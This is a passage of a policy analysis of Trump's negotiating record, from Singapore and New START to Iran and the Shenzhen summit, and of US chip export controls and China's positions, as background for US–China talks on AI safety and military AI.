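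The two leaders tried to fill in the details at Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the main United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted more and left without an agreement. Talks between officials in Stockholm that October ended after a day. Two years after the Singapore summit, North Korea still had its weapons programme and had just blown up the office it used for contacts with the South.

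Kim stopped long-range missile tests from 2018 until 2022, but he had announced that pause before he met Trump, and the Singapore statement did not include it. The most durable restraint of the episode was therefore voluntary. North Korea now shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

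### China's empty chair and the end of New START

New START, which Obama signed with Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (The Signal, *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires*, 2026). In 2020 Trump wanted to replace it with an agreement that covered every Russian warhead and included China. China declined to attend when his envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met the Russians in Vienna that June. Billingslea put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph.

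The Trump administration then sought a smaller deal, and in October 2020 Russia offered to freeze both countries' total warheads for a year. The freeze would have covered short-range weapons, which no treaty had limited. The two governments could not agree on how to verify it before Trump lost the election. Biden then extended New START for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed.

As that extension ran out, Putin proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the central limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea," but Washington never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In January, Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." He also wanted "a couple of other players" involved (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). American and Russian representatives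 reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

New START expired on February 5. In a post that day, Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and said experts should work on a modernised one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026).

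No treaty has replaced New START. Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither country has inspected the other's forces under the treaty since 2020. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" and would take experts a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

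The administration has also been unclear about which deal it wants. Trump said in January that he would make an agreement with Russia without China. After the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, one of his senior arms control officials, said the United States had proposed multilateral talks. Another, Thomas DiNanno, said the priorities were covering all Russian nuclear weapons and addressing the growth of China's stockpile. He added that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president ordered it.

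### The testing order and calls for denuclearisation

On October 30, 2025, shortly before he met Xi at Busan, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The last U.S. nuclear test explosion was in 1992. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The order appears to have led to no U.S. nuclear explosions so far, and it has not produced a new agreement on testing.

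Washington also accuses China of resuming nuclear tests. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year on the sidelines of larger gatherings to discuss the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Trump often says he wants "denuclearization" with Russia and China. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he spoke of the "tremendous amounts of money" that countries spend on nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, saw this as a possible opening for arms control. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) traces such calls back to 2019 and finds no coherent plan behind them. He has repeated the idea for years, so it is not a passing remark, but it led to no three-way meeting until last month.

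### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about 80 minutes, the first three-way talks between American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Trump had promoted the meeting as a chance to work out rules for nuclear arms and to start resolving the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

The resulting declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), makes four short points and mentions neither war. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court, which all three presidents think abuses its powers. In the fourth they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. They also promise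 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but do not say when it would start, who would take part or whether it would cover limits.

A day earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start talks among diplomatic, political and military experts, would be "a significant outcome". That is a reasonable standard for judging the meeting. The leaders made the commitment in Shenzhen, but no government has published any directives.

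In the scathing *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, points out that these three countries, with France and Britain, made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022 and added the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, which has produced no tangible results on arms control. Kimball leads an advocacy group, but he is right that the 2022 statement went further.

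His criticism leaves out two modest signs of movement. China and the United States had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control since November 2023, so China's agreement to any dialogue is a change. Xi's statement also omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, though he may have left it out simply to be polite as host.

Trump said on Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads and China has more than 600, according to AP. Such a cut would leave the United States with at least 3,000, around five times as many as China has now. If Trump described the exchange accurately, Beijing has at least begun to discuss what it would want in return for stopping, though he called deep cuts "a hard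 thing".

The White House also published the declaration, and the passages of the American version quoted in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026) match China's. Trump and Xi met separately on the same day and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Since the two governments were able to agree on a declaration, a shortage of time is a weaker explanation for the lack of a shared text on military AI. It is still part of the explanation, because the presidents could copy the declaration's sentence on nuclear war from 1985, whereas their officials would have had to write a rule on military AI from scratch.

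### A trade deal and two Middle East agreements

The Phase One trade agreement, signed in January 2020, is the closest precedent for a written deal between Trump and Beijing. Trump used tariffs to get China to negotiate, aiming to shrink the trade deficit and change Chinese economic policy. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. It also agreed to protect intellectual property better and to open its market further to American banks and farmers.

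Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases, found that China bought less than 60% of what it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. U.S. farm exports came closest to their target. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX account for part of the shortfall, and Bown had considered the targets unrealistic from the start. China did more to keep its promises to change its rules on finance and food imports. The agreement also stopped the tariff war from escalating for several years, though most tariffs stayed in place.

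Enforcement was weak even though the text ran to dozens of pages. A country that suspected a breach could complain, consult and then impose tariffs. If the other country thought the tariffs unfair, its remedy was to quit the agreement. Washington never used that procedure to punish the missed purchases. The Trump administration opened an investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the buying period ended. Sceptics of arms control complain about this kind of delay between discovering a breach and punishing it, and it happened here even though monthly trade statistics made the shortfall obvious.

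The Abraham Accords of 2020, in which Arab states agreed to establish normal relations with Israel, are Trump's most durable success. He offered each state something it wanted. The United States recognized Morocco's claim to Western Sahara and removed Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and the United Arab Emirates expected to buy F-35 fighters. Five years later, the Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco still had relations with Israel despite the war in Gaza, but Sudan had never finished normalizing relations and the fighter sale had stalled. The three lasting agreements were between governments that had no war to settle and already shared an adversary in Iran, so they provide little evidence of how Trump would restrain a rival.

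The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 was a harder test. Trump published a twenty-point plan, pressed Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu to accept it, and relied on Qatar, Egypt and Turkey to persuade Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Hamas released all twenty living hostages within days of the truce, and Israel freed nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in November. But the parties had put off disarming Hamas and a full Israeli withdrawal, and by the end of the year Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 400 people killed since the truce began. An earlier truce, which Trump's envoy helped Biden's negotiators conclude in January 2025, had collapsed in March because the two sides could not agree on its second phase.

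### Iran: three negotiations and a war

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader to propose a new nuclear agreement, and gave him two months to reach one. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, then held five rounds of talks with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. On June 13, two days before the sixth round was scheduled, Israel attacked Iran. Trump said it was the sixty-first day since his ultimatum. American bombers joined the attack nine days later.

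A second set of negotiations was under way when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026).

The third attempt produced a memorandum of understanding, named after Islamabad, which the United States and Iran signed in June. They agreed to halt the war, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and negotiate a nuclear agreement within 60 days. Hussain (2026) reports in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* that analysts saw a familiar exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief and permission to sell oil. The head of the IAEA offered to help with inspections, which UN News' *US-Iran deal* (2026) called a key sticking point.

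The memorandum resembled an interim deal that Obama's negotiators reached with Iran in 2013, but The Washington Institute's *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* recommends the earlier text for its limited terms and "careful specificity". Obama's negotiators needed another twenty months to reach the full agreement of 2015, whereas Trump had allowed two months for the same step.

No nuclear agreement followed, and fighting broke out again within weeks. On November 8 Trump told CNN that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). Four days later he said he did not need a deal. Vice President JD Vance had recently written to Tehran to propose direct talks, but Trump told him to focus on corruption and crime in cities run by Democrats (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Trump Casts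 Doubt on Iran Talks*). The next day the IAEA asked for urgent access to Isfahan, where it had noticed vehicles near the tunnels believed to hold Iran's enriched uranium.

The same Arms Control Association article describes the war as having ended in June, but Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) still called it an "eight-month war" on November 2. A December 5 Associated Press article, published by PBS News as *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026), reports no end to it.

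By the Arms Control Association's own account, the 2025 strikes set back Iran's programme and stopped enrichment to near weapons grade, although important materials survived. But the attacks probably did harm as a bargaining tactic. They made Trump's threats easier to believe, but because each came while Iran was negotiating, they gave Iran less reason to think that cooperating would keep it safe.

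### How often the talks produced a lasting text

These cases contain ten separate attempts to negotiate something new.

| Attempt | Did the intended parties negotiate? | Joint text | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2018–19 | Yes | Singapore statement | Partly: long tests paused until 2022, no disarmament |
| Three-way nuclear talks, 2020 | Russia only | None | – |
| Phase One, 2019–20 | Yes | Full trade agreement | Partly: purchases far short, tariff truce mostly held |
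| Abraham Accords, 2020 | Yes | Declarations and treaties | Yes, for three of four Arab governments |
| Successor to New START, 2025–26 | Informal contacts only | None | – |
| Gaza, October 2025 | Yes, through mediators | First-phase agreement | Partly: hostages freed, killing continued |
| Iran, spring 2025 | Yes | None | – |
| Iran, early 2026 | Yes | None | – |
| Iran, June 2026 | Yes | Islamabad memorandum | No |
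| Nuclear risks, November 2026 | Yes, at one summit | Shenzhen declaration | Too early to judge |

The intended parties negotiated in eight of the ten cases, and six cases produced a text. One of the six texts has largely held, three have held in part, one has broken down, and one is too new to judge. Seven of the ten cases concerned nuclear weapons, and none has yet produced a limit that inspectors could check.

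The total depends on which negotiations one includes. Trump's replacement for the North American trade agreement and the trade truce with China, which has survived for over a year, would improve the record. His failed talks with Putin in Alaska on the war in Ukraine would make it worse. The outcomes rated "partly" also vary widely, since the Gaza truce freed every living hostage while the Singapore statement led to no disarmament.

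Trump is good at getting an opponent to accept a first step that leaves the difficult terms for later, but the later agreement usually does not come. The Singapore statement led to the failure in Hanoi. A Phase Two trade deal never followed Phase One. The first Gaza truce ended because there was no second phase, and the Islamabad memorandum's 60 days passed without a nuclear agreement. Many negotiators leave the hardest questions until last, so some of these failures would happen to anyone, but Trump also tends to lose interest or change the subject after the announcement. His treatment of Vance's Iran mission is the clearest recent example.

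### Treaty violations and the price of American promises

Trump's defenders argue that the agreements he withdrew from were already failing. Their case is strongest on the INF Treaty, because the Obama administration had found Russia in violation and NATO agreed with that finding. The treaty also barred the United States from fielding land-based missiles that China was free to build. Their case is weaker on Open Skies, because Russia had restricted some flights but still allowed most of them, and America's allies wanted to stay in the treaty.

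New START falls somewhere between these. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. DiNanno said Russia's advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". American opponents of the treaty also argued that it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to an extension. However, accepting Putin's offer to extend the limits for a year would have carried little risk, since the United States could have left the arrangement at any time.

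The argument that violations justified withdrawal is weakest for the Iran nuclear deal, because inspectors said Iran was complying. The deal's opponents had a serious point that its limits would expire, but the US withdrawal in 2018 removed those limits years early.

Critics say each withdrawal makes the next American promise less credible. Suppose China would lose 6 points by making a concession on AI and gain 10 if Washington kept its promise in return. China should accept only if it thinks Washington is more than 60% likely to keep the promise. If past withdrawals lower China's estimate from 70% to 50%, the deal fails unless Washington raises the value of its offer above 12 points or delivers part of it in advance.

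The record supports a limited version of the argument that broken American promises discourage disarmament. Kim met Trump five weeks after the United States left the Iran deal, and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum after two attacks during negotiations. Both governments negotiated despite their distrust, though it may have affected what each would give up first. Neither surrendered its nuclear material in return for an American promise. North Korea had also refused to disarm under earlier presidents, so broken promises cannot fully explain its refusal.

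The legal form of an agreement gave limited protection against US withdrawal. The JCPOA was a political commitment that the Senate never approved, and in 2015 forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran that a future president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". The Senate had approved the INF and Open Skies treaties, but this secured only six months' notice of withdrawal. Beijing may therefore discount promises from any American president, not only Trump.

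### What the cases can show about AI talks

Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate. Even if each of the seven nuclear attempts had an independent 35% chance of producing a limit that inspectors could check, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. The attempts are also not independent, because three were with Iran. With only three unrelated efforts (North Korea, Iran, and Russia with China), even a true success rate of 63% would leave about a 5% chance of no successes.

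The cases also lack a fair comparison with other presidents. Kimball says the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than fifteen years, which covers much of Obama's presidency and all of Biden's. So some of Trump's failures were due to the war in Ukraine, China's build-up and opponents who did not want to disarm. News coverage also favours dramatic summits and withdrawals, so a quiet arrangement that worked would be easy to miss.

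Trump's negotiations with China are more relevant than those with North Korea and Iran, which he could threaten with overwhelming force. China has nuclear weapons and controls metals that American industry needs. Its record with Trump is mixed. It refused nuclear talks in 2020, signed the Phase One trade deal that year but missed its purchase targets, and accepted a nuclear dialogue in 2026. Only Phase One tested whether China would carry out detailed promises to Trump.

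Trump's record is better evidence of how AI talks would proceed than of whether they would succeed. He can plausibly get Xi to agree to another short text, since he has obtained such texts from more hostile governments. His record gives much less reason to expect that officials will fill in the details afterwards, and the incident channel depends on that work. It would be safer to settle the channel's triggers and contact offices before the presidents announce anything further.

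Phase One also shows the value of terms that outsiders can measure. Bown could prove that China had missed its targets because the agreement contained figures and both countries publish trade data. By contrast, outsiders might never find out if either military broke a promise to keep humans "involved" in major decisions.

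## American leverage, staffing and policy signals

Trump used tariffs to get the Phase One trade deal, but he can no longer threaten them as freely. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them, and the other trade laws are slower to use or narrower in scope. Washington's main leverage on AI is over compute, because the best AI chips rely on American designs and fall under American export controls. The administration has loosened and tightened those controls several times since April 2025.

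### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to satisfy earlier American controls. The administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% he had asked for, as Ruwitch (2025) reports in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said he might allow a weakened version of the newer Blackwell chip for 30% to 50%. AMD, a rival American chipmaker, also accepted the 15% terms. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the headline of the Associated Press's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025) called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional.

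On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government found a safer way to collect this money through an import tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that a Taiwanese company makes the H200, and the United States charges a 25% tariff on chips that pass through on their way to China. They have to pass through because American laboratories must test them before export.

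That testing requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences for such chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips whose total processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation) is below 21,000 and whose memory is not too fast. The H200 scores about 15,800. An exporter must show that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its American shipments or delay American orders. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

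### How few chips China took

Chinese companies reportedly ordered about two million Nvidia H200 chips in January, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved only 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to China's military.

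Deliveries fell far short of even that. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By September ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

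Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If Nvidia had sold them all for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, a fraction of the usual price. Either most of these chips were not part of that quarter's sales, or the reported number is too high.

Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", AsiaOne reported. Deliveries have been small, but his phrase obscures the cause. Chinese companies wanted the chips in January, and their government held them back to protect domestic chipmakers. Washington would therefore gain little from granting more H200 licences, since Beijing is already refusing chips that Washington has approved.

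### The November tightening

The rule that the Commerce Department filed on November 16 restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres outside China. Many of these companies rented chips this way, and earlier export rules largely did not cover the practice. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which about 760 H200s would supply, and a laboratory training a frontier model uses many times that number.

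The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme that Biden issued in his last days in office, including its controls on exporting model weights.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence. The public can comment until January 19, so Trump will arrive at the Miami summit with a new restriction that he could still soften.

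The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Domestic events explain that timing better than a wish to show strength in negotiations. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and people in Washington were arguing about why nobody had restricted it sooner.

### What the reversals do to Washington's position

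The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that the developments of January 2026, when Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress discussed limits on remote access, "sent mixed signals". Mixed signals can make American offers less valuable. Suppose a Chinese company gains 10 points in a year when it can use American chips but only 2 in a year when Washington cuts it off. Chinese chips would give it a reliable 6. If the chance that access lasts the year is p, relying on American chips makes sense when

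10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 6,

so p must be at least 0.5. Each reversal lowers p. The company, or its government, then has more reason to invest in Chinese chips, and if those improve until they are worth 8, p must be at least 0.75. An offer of access that would have tempted Beijing in 2025 might not do so in 2027.

Reversals can also add to American leverage. A president who has both eased and tightened controls within a year can credibly offer to ease them and threaten to tighten them, and the November rule showed that he would accept lost sales for American companies. But this works only if Beijing believes that its own conduct affects which one it gets, and it has little reason to believe that, given the record.

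| Date | American step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops H20 sales | Tariff war with China |
| May 2025 | Declines to enforce Biden's worldwide licensing scheme | Protests from industry and allies |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales for 15% of revenue | Deal on rare-earth magnets and requests from Nvidia |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows licensed H200 sales for 25% | Busan summit and lobbying by Nvidia |
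| May 2026 | Tells exporters that Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences too | Confusion over which rules still applied |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access | Megaspeed investigation and pressure from Congress |

The clearest exchange was in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it at the time as part of the deal on magnets. The May 2026 guidance only restated a requirement from 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Most of the other steps followed pressure from American companies, allies or legislators. To Beijing, American chip policy must seem to depend little on what China does, which gives China little reason to make concessions in return for changes to it.

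Even the current American limit on chip sales to China is unclear. Bessent said on November 13 that Trump had made it "very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But the administration had already licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s, the H100's more capable successor, and a week later Bessent named the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy. He may have misspoken the first time, but even a slip matters because he is Washington's chief negotiator on AI.

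### Why the Treasury leads, and who is missing

Bessent got the AI talks because he was already negotiating with He Lifeng on trade, and he has since gained influence over chips. An unusual disclaimer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. A negotiator who helps write the export rules can make more believable offers about them. But *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US trade representative said chip controls did not come up in Beijing in May, and the Americans also kept them out of September's AI talks.

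The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to China but objects to the Treasury's role, arguing that a finance ministry "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". R Street, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who want results for a summit will agree to binding terms they do not understand. It opposes binding limits no matter who negotiates them, but its point about expertise doesn't depend on that. The point applies more to an exchange of testing methods, which Bessent said in November he wanted, than to an emergency phone line.

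Other parts of the government that might supply the expertise have shrunk or changed purpose:

- **State Department:** A reorganisation in 2025 merged the bureau for arms control with the one for nonproliferation, and the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees that July. Its senior arms control officials, DiNanno and Yeaw, have been busy with nuclear weapons.
- **National Security Council:** The White House put more than 100 of its staff on leave in May 2025. An NSC official had jointly led Biden's delegation at Geneva.
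- **Commerce Department:** Its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more emphasis on security and competitiveness. Congress had allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, a tiny budget for testing frontier models.

The testing centre is the best source of technical help for the talks because its staff have evaluated both American and Chinese models. But it reports to Lutnick, whose department Bessent has criticised on television.

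| | SALT I | New START | AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead American | Gerard Smith, head of the government's arms control agency | Rose Gottemoeller, a State Department arms control specialist | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary |
| Expertise on the team | A physicist, a general, a former ambassador to Moscow and a veteran defence official | Specialists from the State Department, Pentagon and Energy Department | No published delegation |
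| Time spent | Two and a half years | About a year | One known session, during a trade round |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the dialogue is a few months old and has not tried to limit anything. Smith's team could also draw on two decades of government work on missiles, whereas most leading AI experts work for private companies. An American delegation would probably have to borrow experts from those companies, which would have a commercial interest in the terms.

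### Mixed signals on safeguards

Two days after Bessent announced his proposal for an incident channel, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI. He expressed a similar view in a post that week about leaving AI "exactly where it is."

Bessent's proposal is compatible with these statements because warnings between governments do not restrict anyone. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will discuss AI risks as long as American companies do not have to change anything.

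Even a warning system would need AI companies to report incidents quickly. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. That is far too slow if an AI agent is already inside another country's networks. A federal duty to report within hours would show Washington's commitment to the incident channel more convincingly than another speech by Bessent.

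The administration has shown that it will restrict a frontier model, though it lifted the restrictions in summer 2026. Beijing could take this as proof that Washington acts when it sees a danger, or that American restrictions do not last. Either way, the episode is stronger evidence than Trump's speech, because restricting a company involves a much greater sacrifice than giving a speech.

Trump sounds much friendlier toward China than his own government does. *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) reports that he defended Chinese students in America during his May visit to Beijing and played down spying as something both countries do. In the weeks before that trip, his State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. Axios'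 *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* describes these moves as the work of hawks who wanted to undercut the case for better relations. Some of the moves may have been routine enforcement. A president can also use tough subordinates to make his own offers look generous, but that works only if he can restrain them once he has a deal.

### Treasury against Commerce

On November 13 Bessent complained that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Three days later Trump said he understood both sides. He suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department responded that they had been investigating Megaspeed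 since 2024.

If Trump's guess is right, Commerce held back a restriction to protect the truce. That would have been a concession, but nobody told Beijing about it, so Washington could not ask for anything in return. By November 20 Bessent was playing down the dispute, and Trump said he had not lost confidence in Lutnick. Treasury and Commerce still share control of chip policy, so a Chinese negotiator who dislikes Bessent's terms could reasonably wait to see whether Lutnick's department is more flexible.

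### What Congress can stop

The strongest recent challenge to Trump's chip policy came from his own party. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records for chip sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. The House has also passed a Republican bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed tracking chips after sale, letting Congress review chip licences, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

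Congressional review of chip licences would matter most for negotiations. The administration can now change its chip rules without advance notice or public comment, as it did in January, so Trump could offer China better terms in Miami and deliver them within weeks. If Congress could block licences, Xi would have reason to doubt that Trump could deliver them. That power would also make a US promise not to sell chips more durable, because a president could not quietly reverse it.

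Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees and can demand documents about chip licences and Trump's promises to Xi. American policy on China may not soften, since legislators of both parties want tighter chip controls. David Meale, a former senior diplomat at the American embassy in Beijing, told Seth that turning Trump's warmth into policy would run into a "deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk". Trump can veto bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

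Trump can still agree to a lot without Congress. He can make an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, doesn't need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The 1963 hotline agreement and the Incidents at Sea agreement both took this form. As commander-in-chief, he could also order the armed forces to keep humans involved in decisions that use AI.

Trump has less power to agree to limits on weapons on his own. A 1961 law bars the government from committing to limit American arms "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nixon used the second route for the SALT I freeze on missiles, which both houses approved in 1972, but Senator Henry Jackson attached a demand that any future treaty allow the United States forces at least equal to the Soviet Union's. A cap on military AI would probably fall under the 1961 law if it were strict enough to matter. Trump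 would probably need new legislation to limit the size of American companies' data centres.

The State Department must send Congress the text of binding executive agreements, and since 2023 the law has also covered important non-binding ones. If officials wrote down what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen, Congress would probably be entitled to see it.

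## What China wants and what it has refused

Even if Congress left Trump free to make an offer on AI, Beijing would still have to want it. Chinese officials have published long lists of principles for governing AI worldwide but have said much less about what they want from Washington. Three weeks before the September summit, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, leaving Washington to shape much of it. She helps run a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the complaint comes from within China's policy community.

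### What China asks for

In its thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for the United Nations to be "the main channel" for governing AI and asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also wants risk testing, shared information about threats, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Some of this resembles what Bessent proposed a year later. But the plan sets no limit on models or compute and does not mention military AI.

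In July 2026 Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement, and it will be based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, but it gives China a body of its own alongside the UN process that China says should lead. Xiao writes that some in Washington see the new organization as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains.

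Xi told the conference that AI must always stay under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Chinese officials often use this phrase to criticise American export controls, so Xi was pairing his safety principle with a complaint about chip controls, as China did in Geneva in 2024.

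*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, states that humans must take ultimate responsibility for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This is stronger than Bessent's word "involved", so China could sign a joint sentence about human control without changing its published policy. But the word "relevant" leaves room for exceptions. At UN talks in 2022, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of the traits it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

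China wants more than permission to buy American chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in AI talks. The Fudan researchers think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. They say the American fee and the testing of chips on American soil raise fears of tampering, and that accepting these conditions would recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. Chinese companies can also buy domestic chips, which made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025.

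This helps explain why Beijing held back H200s that Washington had approved. It also suggests that China might value a promise of no new restrictions more than another batch of licences. Xiao asks for a modest version of that promise, in which neither government would impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington later imposed such measures before Shenzhen.
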